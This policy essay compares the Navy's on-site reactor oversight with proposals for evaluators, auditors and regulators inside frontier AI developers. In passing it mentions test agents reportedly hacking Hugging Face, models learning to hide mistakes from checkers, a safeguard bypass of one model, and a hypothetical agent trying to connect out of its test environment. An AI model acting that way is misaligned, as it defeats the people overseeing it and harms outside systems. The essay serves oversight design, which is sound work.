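The Federation of American Scientists calls the nuclear analogy "informative and incomplete," which also fairly describes the naval one. The naval analogy can suggest questions to ask a developer, even where it can't answer them. For example, the Navy's rule about a stuck control rod suggests asking whether the developer could still stop a model if any one of its safeguards failed.

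## How commercial AI developers differ from naval contractors

Publicly traded companies build the Navy's nuclear-powered ships and their reactors. HII, which owns Newport News Shipbuilding, had revenue of $12.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. General Dynamics owns Electric Boat, the only other builder of these ships. BWX Technologies (BWXT) makes the reactors and their fuel. It reported a profit of $330 million for 2025, and its share price rose 55 percent that year.

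All these companies have shareholders to satisfy, and they still work under Naval Reactors' oversight. HII warns its investors that the Navy and other agencies can fine its nuclear operations or shut them down. Frontier AI developers and the Navy's contractors are both privately owned. The important differences between them are who buys the product and who pays when the work stops.

### A single customer

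The Navy provided 81 percent of HII's revenue in 2025. HII has no other customer for a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, so if Naval Reactors refuses to let a reactor start, the company cannot sell the ship to a buyer with lower standards. A market's only buyer, which economists call a monopsonist, can insist on conditions, such as permanent inspectors, that a company with other customers might refuse.

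BWXT has more customers, including civilian power companies, and the US government's share of its revenue fell from 76 percent in 2024 to 68 percent in 2025. But most of the revenue in its government business comes from the Program. Some of its federal contracts also require notice before it sells or closes a plant, and then give the government an exclusive right to negotiate a purchase.

The laboratories depend on the Navy even more. NASA found in 2003 that Bettis and Knolls did no work unrelated to Naval Reactors. Their managers therefore have no other product whose deadline might compete with a safety requirement. NASA also described many of the key suppliers as "basically captive contractors."

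The Navy also bears much of the cost of delay. When the government changes a requirement or delays the work, HII can ask for more money or a later delivery date, and large requests are common at the end of a shipbuilding contract. If the government cancels a contract for its own convenience, the company normally recovers its costs and the profit on the work it has finished. Its Navy contracts also generally protect it against losses from a nuclear accident.

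This protection has limits. Most contracts in BWXT's government business pay a fee that depends mainly on how actual costs compare with a target. If the company bore 30 percent of any overrun, for example, spending an extra $10 million to redo a doubtful part would cost it $3 million. This kind of oversight can evidently work on companies that lose some money by being careful, provided they can afford the loss and cannot avoid it by selling to someone else.

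A market with one buyer also tends to end up with very few sellers. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 8* says BWXT has a "virtual monopoly" on the Navy's reactors, so the Navy could hardly punish the company by switching suppliers. Two former directors of Naval Reactors also sit on contractors' boards. Retired Admiral Kirkland Donald is HII's chairman, and John Richardson is on BWXT's board. No public evidence suggests that either man favored his future company. But a serving director can see that such seats exist, which creates another risk of capture.

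### What a halt would cost an AI developer

Frontier AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, and the US government is one customer among many. Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). By November its annual run rate, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, was $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

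Anthropic kept growing after the federal government tried to stop being its customer, but HII could not survive if the Navy did the same. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

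A halt to its sales would hurt Anthropic much more. Its revenue is running at $81 billion a year, so a month without any would cost it about $6.8 billion, nearly three times what Naval Reactors has requested to fund its civilian side for a full year. The loss would probably be smaller, because an overseer would be more likely to stop one model than all of them, and many customers could make do with an older one. But the company would still have to pay most of its bills. It has nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, and it was already losing more money as it grew, as Deutscher reported in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026).

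No customer would reimburse the company for any of this, and some would move to a rival. The lost time might matter as much as the lost money. A month's delay is a small part of the nearly four years HII takes to refuel and overhaul an aircraft carrier, but it may be a large part of the time an AI developer has before a competitor releases something better.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November, valuing the company at more than $1.4 trillion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Its executives had earlier met major investors to calm concerns about slowing growth, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027. Google competes with both companies and owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion.

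Anthropic's unusual structure is meant to resist some of this pressure. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The board could therefore lawfully accept an expensive halt, but it could not make Anthropic's rivals stop too.

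Anthropic's safety policy may show the effect of competition. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from the opinion newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe, then replaced that promise in February 2026 with published goals that it grades itself on. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors." This does not prove that competition caused the change, but a naval shipyard would not need such an appendix because Naval Reactors sets the requirements for both private yards.

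The two industries also differ in who would pay for a disaster. The government would pay for most of the damage from a naval reactor accident, so it has a financial reason to prevent one. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The victims would probably bear any losses that the developer and its insurers could not pay.

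### Why rivals keep faults to themselves

In 2003, headquarters was sharing event reports among the Program's sites and making its leading experts on processes such as welding and heat treatment available to every site and contractor.

The two private submarine builders, HII and Electric Boat, have little reason to hide improvements such as a better welding method from each other. They build different sections of each Virginia-class submarine and take turns with the reactor plant and final assembly, so a bad weld from one may end up in a ship that the other has to deliver. The government also generally receives rights to technology that a company develops under government contracts, and can let other companies use it.

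AI developers have much more to lose than naval contractors from reporting problems. If a developer discovers that its newest model has learned to hide mistakes from the people checking it, other developers may have the same problem because they use similar training methods. But a useful report would have to explain how the company trained the model, which its rivals would like to know. Rivals could also use the report to win customers, and it might become evidence in a lawsuit.

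Reporting a fault can also lead to government action. In mid-2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business apparently alerted them, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it was presumably not trying to harm the company. Still, any developer watching would have learned that reporting a fault in a model, whether its own or a competitor's, can take that model off the market.

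In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Companies have a common interest in stopping criminals who attack all of them, but they have less reason to tell each other about internal failures that no outsider knows about.

An overseer with staff at every developer could partly solve this problem. It could learn of a fault at one company and warn the others without naming the company, much as NASA's confidential reporting system does for pilots. But there are thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier AI developers, so the others could often guess the source.

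### Pay, clearances and empty posts

An overseer also needs people who can judge the work. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that most people with the skill to test frontier models properly now work for private companies. The federal government's general pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. In 2025, frontier AI developers advertised salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 for experienced researchers, and shares in the company could be worth more than the salary. OpenAI's chief executive said the same year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

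Competitive salaries would cost little in total. Naval Reactors had 300 engineers at headquarters in 2003, and paying that many AI specialists $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue run rate. Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main bank regulators pay more than the general federal pay scale. Company shares are harder to match, because an overseer could not let its staff own part of the companies they inspect.

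Naval Reactors avoids much of this competition by hiring new graduates and training them itself. A young engineer who wants to work on naval propulsion has few other places to go, but a talented AI graduate can go straight to a developer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships in return for government service, as intelligence agencies do, and making evaluating AI models a stable career. That could work, although the knowledge of people who spent decades away from the developers might go out of date much sooner than a reactor engineer's would.

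In 2022 the Pentagon chose an office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. But by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorized posts for this work, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Low pay is probably not the only reason. The Pentagon cut about 78,000 civilian jobs in 2025, a tenth of its civilian workforce, and froze hiring, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. DefenseScoop reported that senior leaders and technical staff were leaving its main AI office in large numbers. GAO has recommended that the department finish working out who belongs to its AI workforce, and lists the recommendation as open.

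Naval Reactors kept more than nine in ten of its civilian posts filled in fiscal year 2025, when much of the government was shrinking, so a federal office can keep technical staff through a period of cuts. Its own legal protection and the reputation it has built over decades probably help, and a new AI office would have neither.

Security clearances would make hiring harder still. BWXT's employees need clearances for naval work, and normally only US citizens can hold one. AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their undergraduate degree in China than in the United States. If the government classified a model the way it classifies a reactor, some of the people who built the model could no longer work on it.

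An overseer could avoid most of this by clearing its own staff and classifying only the most dangerous findings. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar system in which ratings are public, some findings go only to the developer, and details about dangerous capabilities are classified.

### The legal power to enter and to stop

Naval Reactors' representatives can enter a private shipyard because its owner agreed to admit them in order to do the work. An AI overseer would need another legal basis for access. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares several possibilities, drawing on a study of seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It focuses mainly on protecting models from theft and misuse, but an overseer of safety would face similar choices.

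| Legal basis | Daily access to the developer | Power to halt work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Yes, if access is a condition of a license | Yes | Congress has to pass it, and it burdens companies most |
| Conditions on government purchases | Only at companies that want the business | Only over what the government buys | A company can do without the government |
| Emergency powers | Mostly reports and test results | Uncertain | Courts may object, and companies cannot plan for it |
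| Public ownership | Yes | Yes | Enormous cost, and the owner profits from faster releases |

Mitch and colleagues describe a law under which a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers in person, test their defenses and suspend operations if necessary. They expect this to produce the best security and the widest compliance.

Such a law would have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. Inspectors can get one fairly easily, but a field representative couldn't practically make surprise visits if each one needed a judge's approval. The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.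 Nuclear power companies admit resident inspectors as a condition of their licenses, and Congress could probably require the same of AI developers.

Inspections could also expose developers' trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep the company's data confidential and then discloses or uses it. Federal employees can already go to prison for revealing trade secrets without permission. Developers might still worry that an inspector will see several companies' training methods and then take a job at a competitor. Clear rules on what inspectors may copy and where they may work afterward would reduce this risk, but inspectors would still remember what they had seen.

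Conditions on government purchases avoid most of these legal problems because companies accept them voluntarily. But because companies can also refuse them, Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict conditions could drive developers away. A government can also use its buying power for purposes other than safety. In its dispute with Anthropic, the government was trying to remove the company's limits on government use of its models. Courts have disagreed about one of the government's methods, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a district court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to hear the case.

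Presidents can also claim emergency powers. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, requiring developers to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Such reports give the government far less information than daily access would, and the act probably does not let a president stop a company from training a model. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the war, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Cairo Review argues that the restriction on Fable 5 left it unclear who had the power to make such a decision, and warns that unpredictable interventions could drive users toward Chinese models.

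Buying the developers would give the government clear authority over them, but Anthropic alone would cost more than $1.4 trillion at its November share price. The Cairo Review expects a takeover to cause years of disputes about compensation, liability and intellectual property, and many researchers might leave. A smaller stake, which interests President Trump, would be cheaper, but it would not give government engineers access to the work. The government would also profit from earlier model releases, which would bring back the conflict of interest that Congress ended at the Atomic Energy Commission.

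Of these options, only a new law seems able to provide both daily access and the power to halt work at every developer. It could also halt work at all American companies with similar models, so that none lost customers to a domestic rival by stopping, though they could still lose customers to foreign developers.

### Naval practice in civilian nuclear power

Naval practice has already moved into civilian industry, with mixed results. The earliest case is the Shippingport power station, which Naval Reactors developed with Duquesne Light Company, Pittsburgh's power company. Duquesne's employees ran the station from 1957 to 1982. Naval Reactors trained and examined them, and its on-site representative could order a shutdown. The station never had a reactor accident.

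Shippingport shows that Naval Reactors could oversee a private company's staff at a civilian power station. But the government owned the reactor, and Duquesne bought steam from it to make electricity. No competitor could take Duquesne's customers during a shutdown, and the company had not paid most of the reactor's cost. Naval Reactors did not oversee the reactors that power companies began buying for themselves in the 1960s. Shippingport is therefore weak evidence of how an AI developer would respond to the same oversight.

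After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, Congress asked what the civilian industry could learn from the Navy. In May, Rickover described his methods to a House subcommittee, including operator training, technical competence at headquarters and personal responsibility. He warned that "trying to select one aspect as the key one will not work" because each part of the Program depended on all the others. More than twenty years later, NASA cited his 1979 comments on naval and commercial plants as a summary of the office's training.

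The accident supports him. The four operators on duty when it began were all veterans of the nuclear Navy. Early on, they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because their instruments misled them and they had been trained to worry about too much water in the system. They were working with a different design from the Navy's, a confusing control room and a company that had not told them about a similar event at another plant 18 months earlier. An AI overseer that hired excellent inspectors but changed nothing else might get similarly disappointing results.

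The industry's response suggests Rickover was too pessimistic about others borrowing some of his methods. In December 1979 the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first captain of Nautilus, and Navy veterans filled many of its senior posts. INPO sends teams of experts to evaluate each station about every two years, much as Naval Reactors' headquarters does at shipyards. It also accredits training and tells every company about significant faults at any plant.

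INPO could not shut down a reactor or fine anyone, so it relied on embarrassment and financial pressure. It graded each station and showed the companies' chief executives how their stations compared with the others. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules and the companies were gaining experience.

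The Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania showed the limits of relying on embarrassment. INPO criticized its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the station to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and its top executives soon left. INPO's criticism became much more effective once an agency with legal power had acted.

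INPO also kept its reports secret. It gave some to the Commission on the condition that it not release them, and a group called the Critical Mass Energy Project sued to get them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold information that a company gives it voluntarily and would not normally publish. An industry body for AI could use the same protection to make developers more willing to report faults. The public would have to trust the body's judgment, as it has to trust Naval Reactors.

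INPO probably worked mainly because its members had little to lose by cooperating. Most power companies in 1979 were local monopolies that could recover their reasonable costs from customers, so a company that admitted a fault did not lose sales to a neighboring one. Many plants later had to compete to sell electricity, and they continued to share reports. That is encouraging for AI, but electricity is the same whoever makes it, and a report about a faulty pump does not help a competitor design a better product.

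The companies also believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" in the title of his 1994 book about INPO. A disaster at one AI developer could likewise bring strict limits on all of them. But until any limits took effect, its customers would still want a model, and its rivals would be eager to supply one.

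## On-site oversight of AI developers in 2026, compared with the naval model

In the fall of 2026, several frontier AI developers promised to let outsiders check their safety work from the inside, although no federal law required it. By early December, Anthropic had begun giving a team of third-party evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and six companies had agreed to hire auditors. Lawmakers in Washington and California had introduced bills to require such checks. Most of these plans let outsiders see the work but leave the company to decide whether to stop it, which is their biggest difference from Naval Reactors.

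### The September offers

In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit third-party evaluator, investigated. According to the policy writer Anton Leicht, METR had six days to investigate and then had to keep explaining what it had not been allowed to do. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction.

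Anthropic's chief executive responded on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He also committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Their access would be permanent, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). The evaluators would get desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings without Anthropic editing them, and could say what access the company had refused.

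OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expressed support for Amodei's plan within hours. In *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Ough (2026) gives as a reason for caution that OpenAI announced a special safety unit, Superalignment, in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Ough thinks Amodei's plan might last longer because it could keep legislators from interfering. But a company might lose interest in its evaluators once legislators stopped paying attention to it.

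On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with an open letter setting out evaluators' own conditions. According to the summary in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signers wanted the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces that a company's own assessors have. They also wanted direct contact with the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialties at each developer. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

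Like a naval field office's private letters to the director, contact with the board would prevent managers from filtering what the evaluators reported. But the board is part of the company, and none of the conditions in The News International's summary gives the evaluators the power to stop work.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators would examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. This resembles the argument for Naval Reactors that experts on the inside must check what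 the public cannot see, although here the company chose the experts.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

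The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

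These deadlines are oddly ordered, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The company would also write those standards itself, whereas Naval Reactors writes the requirements for its contractors.

The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this goodwill with a legal duty. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to the Institute for Law and AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the act would require the largest developers to retain licensed "independent verification organizations." These private bodies would audit how a developer manages risk and report to federal overseers.

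The bill has not become law. Before the November elections, Leicht doubted that Congress would pass anything in time. Some of the pressure for a law now comes from the industry. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and argued that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

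### California's bill

California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap, because it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

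In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organizations, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. (LawAI's essay lists SB 813 as having failed, but Johnson reports that Newsom signed it.) Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the most advanced developers.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarizes AB 1, a December 7 bill that applies most strictly to companies spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The state would assign evaluators to work inside these companies. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before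 using it internally and before releasing it.

The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. These could include halting a model's training, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. An evaluator who saw something dangerous would apparently have to persuade the office to act. Inspectors at civilian nuclear plants likewise depend on their agency to act, but a naval field representative can stop the work first and explain afterward.

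A companion bill, SB 27, would go further by requiring developers to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also limit the computing power developers could use to make AI improve itself, according to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

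The state's attorney general supports both bills, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed them. But the legislative session does not start in earnest until January 4, 2027, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign whatever passes. The final version of AB 1 could be quite different.

### The federal testing center

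The federal government has a testing center in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its position is less secure than Naval Reactors'. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reported that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

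An informal reporting line may lead to quicker action by getting a test result to the White House sooner. An unwritten request to the center's staff could also let political officials learn of an awkward result early and press for a different one. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Naval Reactors' director also has direct access to senior officials, but that access is written into an executive order that Congress has protected, and it exists so that the director can raise safety concerns.

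Federal review also tends to come late in a model's development. An executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then submit those models for review and fix any flaws before release. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the process as voluntary. A review before release does not cover the months in which a company may already be using the model internally.

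### How the arrangements compare

The table sets these arrangements beside Naval Reactors. Only METR's work at Anthropic and the testing center were operating in early December 2026.

| | Presence | Access | Expertise | Who pays | Who receives reports | Power to halt | Security of tenure | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Permanent field offices | Nearly all work and records | Its own engineers | Congress | The director | Yes, on the spot | Eight-year term for the director, and a law protecting the office | Design reviews, GAO and Congress |
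| METR at Anthropic | Desks and badges promised | Similar to an employee's | Specialists in testing models | Not developers, according to METR | Anthropic and the public | None announced | Depends on Anthropic | Readers of its published findings |
| Auditors under the accord | Up to each company | Up to each company | Up to each company | The company | Probably the company | None announced | Depends on the company | None announced |
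| FRONTIER Act | Audits, not necessarily permanent | Risk management | Licensed private auditors | Usually the developer | Federal overseers | Apparently none for the auditor | Usually depends on the developer | Federal licensing |
| California's AB 1 | Evaluators inside large developers | Presumably set by the state | Evaluators the state selects | Unclear | Presumably the state | Emergency orders from a state office | Assigned by the state | Legislature and courts |
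| Federal testing center | None permanent | Mainly models that developers submit | Government testers | Congress | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | None of its own | Depends on the administration | GAO and Congress |

METR's staff may see as much at Anthropic as a field representative sees at a naval laboratory. But Anthropic could continue a training run over their objections, and it could decline to renew the arrangement if they became too troublesome. AB 1 comes closest to the naval model because a public body would choose the evaluators and could order a halt.

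One advantage of the AI arrangements over the naval one is that METR can tell the public what it found and what it was not shown, while a field representative's reports stay inside the Program and may never become public. Publication is a weak substitute for the power to stop work, but it gives customers, legislators and other researchers a chance to object.

### Civil servants, third parties or hired auditors

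People who agree that developers need overseers on the inside still disagree about who should employ them.

In a post for GovAI, an AI policy research organization, Peter Wills argues for having civil servants oversee AI developers. Wills calls the approach "supervision" and models it on how governments oversee banks. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings and question employees at any level, and would have discretion to act on what they learned. The law would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors might mostly pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

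This discretion would help because there are still few precise requirements for AI. A supervisor could act on a worrying pattern before anyone had written a rule about it. Wills accepts that, with this discretion, companies may not know how to comply, and supervisors may act arbitrarily or use their powers too eagerly. Supervisors may also become too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries.

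Leicht would use third parties instead, partly because the government doesn't have enough skilled people. Several agencies are also competing to run AI policy, so if one hires experts and another wins, their expertise may go unused. An independent evaluator could work for whichever agency won.

Another of Leicht's arguments is that developers' staff trust evaluators more than they would trust government officials. Evaluators already know the safety teams, whereas employees would stop posting in an internal chat channel if NSA staff joined it. Leicht also thinks placing government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's practice.

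In Leicht's plan, evaluators would investigate incidents and watch the company continuously, because many of the worst risks come from decisions made long before a model is finished, such as how to set up its training. The evaluators would have little authority of their own, so if they saw an imminent danger, they would call someone in the government who could intervene.

The shortage of skilled officials justifies starting with third-party evaluators, but not relying on them permanently. Naval Reactors also began with a handful of people who were still learning about reactors. A government that never hires its own experts can't tell whether its evaluators are doing a good job. Crawford and Krahn made this objection to hollow organizations, and Leicht partly concedes it by accepting that the evaluators would also need government oversight.

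Familiarity between evaluators and developers can help them communicate over chat, but it can also be an early stage of capture. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

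Such ties are hard to avoid in so small a field, and hiring civil servants would not remove them. Of the people who wrote or advised on the *Trust but Verify* report about California's law, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and one at the state office that would issue emergency orders under AB 1. Leicht's best reply to the concern about capture is that the danger is greater while companies can decide whether to have evaluators at all. An evaluator with a legal mandate could displease the company without risking its access.

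A third group would let developers hire licensed private auditors. They argue that agencies understand AI less well than the companies do, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date. They would therefore have the government set the level of safety and let auditors compete to find the best ways of checking it.

LawAI objects that the auditors would compete for the developers' business. Suppose one auditor takes two weeks and rarely delays a release, while another takes six weeks and often finds faults. If a month's delay could cost the developer billions of dollars, it has a strong reason to hire the first auditor next time. The second may then become quicker and more lenient to stay in business.

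As an alternative, LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own money. This could work for moderate accidents, but it would work less well for a catastrophe too large for insurers to cover, because an insurer can't lose more than it has and so has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond that.

A simpler remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic itself has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping." AB 1 would also have the state assign evaluators. Developers could still cover the cost by paying the government a fee, as many banks do for their supervision.

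Naval Reactors directs and audits another agency's inspectors at its most critical suppliers. A public office for AI could direct and audit evaluators from METR or a similar group in the same way. The evaluators would supply skills that the government lacks, while the office's own engineers would decide what to look for and judge whether the evaluators had found it. The office would still need some experts of its own, but far fewer than if it did all the work itself.

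### Continuous access and the desk on site

Stationing overseers on site is the most visible part of the naval model, but for AI it may matter less than continuous access to the developer's records. A field representative has to be at a shipyard because the welds and valves are there. Most of an AI developer's work is in code, logs, messages and test results, which an overseer could read from another city. An evaluator would learn more from reading training logs remotely than from working on site without access to them.

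Bank regulators also use teams that follow the same company for years and can ask for more information whenever something looks wrong. Large banks send their supervisors some figures every day. In the United States, one of the main regulators keeps staff permanently at the largest banks, while British regulators mostly do not. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important banking groups.

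Remote methods can also protect the secrets of both the developer and the evaluator. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. An outside evaluator of a private model normally has to send its questions to the developer, which could then train the model to answer them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers almost never share the weights. In the Gemini test, special hardware confirmed which software was running, and Google never saw the questions. The evaluator did not see the parts of the code that Google wanted to hide.

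This method is useful for testing a finished model, although it still depended on trusting Google at some points. It would not reveal whether employees were using a more dangerous version internally, or whether a manager had told them to skip a safety check.

Overseers on site are more likely to hear about employees' concerns. Leicht imagines evaluators sitting in the cafeteria as well as reading logs, and an employee may mention a worry over lunch that they would not put in writing. Working on site also makes some security problems easier to solve, because the most sensitive material can stay on the company's computers. Remote access gives hackers another way in, and Wills notes that supervisors could become targets themselves.

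A sensible arrangement would probably put live access to records first and add an on-site team to interpret them. That team could be smaller than a comparable shipyard office.

### A field office for 4,000 employees

A frontier AI developer with 4,000 employees would need a field office of about 100 people at the naval laboratories' 2003 ratio of one field representative to 39 employees, or about 35 at their apparent present ratio of one to 115. The Federal Reserve's teams in 2014 were smaller still. The larger number is easier to defend for AI, at least at first, because the overseers would lack settled requirements and the models change every few months.

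Overseeing one company on site could easily occupy 100 people, as a rough illustration shows. Some of the work would continue day and night, because training runs and AI agents operate outside office hours. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, and two posts would take ten. Another 30 people might investigate alerts and read records of how the company uses its models internally, while 25 might run their own tests. Fifteen could check the security of the weights and computers. Ten could review plans for new training runs, and the last ten could handle reports and employees' concerns.

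The office would need software to read most of the records. If employees and their AI agents produced a million pages of logs a day, each of those 30 people would have to read more than 33,000. The developer's own monitoring could do the first sorting, but the office would also need its own monitors, because a developer could set its alarms to go off too rarely.

Suppose that at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, an AI agent that is supposed to be working in a closed test environment tries to connect to another company's server. A monitor alerts the representative on duty, who cuts off the agent's network access, saves the records and calls the developer's security staff. If the connection turns out to be harmless, the company has lost a few hours of one agent's work.

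If it is not harmless, the representative writes a deficiency report. A shipyard has a week to reply, but that is probably too long for a fault that other copies of the agent may share, so the office might ask for a first answer within 24 hours. If the company proposes to block that one server, the office could reject this as too narrow, because nobody yet knows how the agent got out or whether it could reach other servers.

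The representatives' power to stop work on the spot should cover urgent steps, such as halting a training run, cutting off an agent's network access or suspending internal use of a new model. They should be slower to switch off a service that hospitals or other customers depend on, which could itself cause harm, and headquarters could make that decision. Headquarters could also require the developer to get permission before starting its largest training runs, using a new model internally or releasing it. These permissions would be the closest equivalents to the naval director's permission to take a reactor critical.

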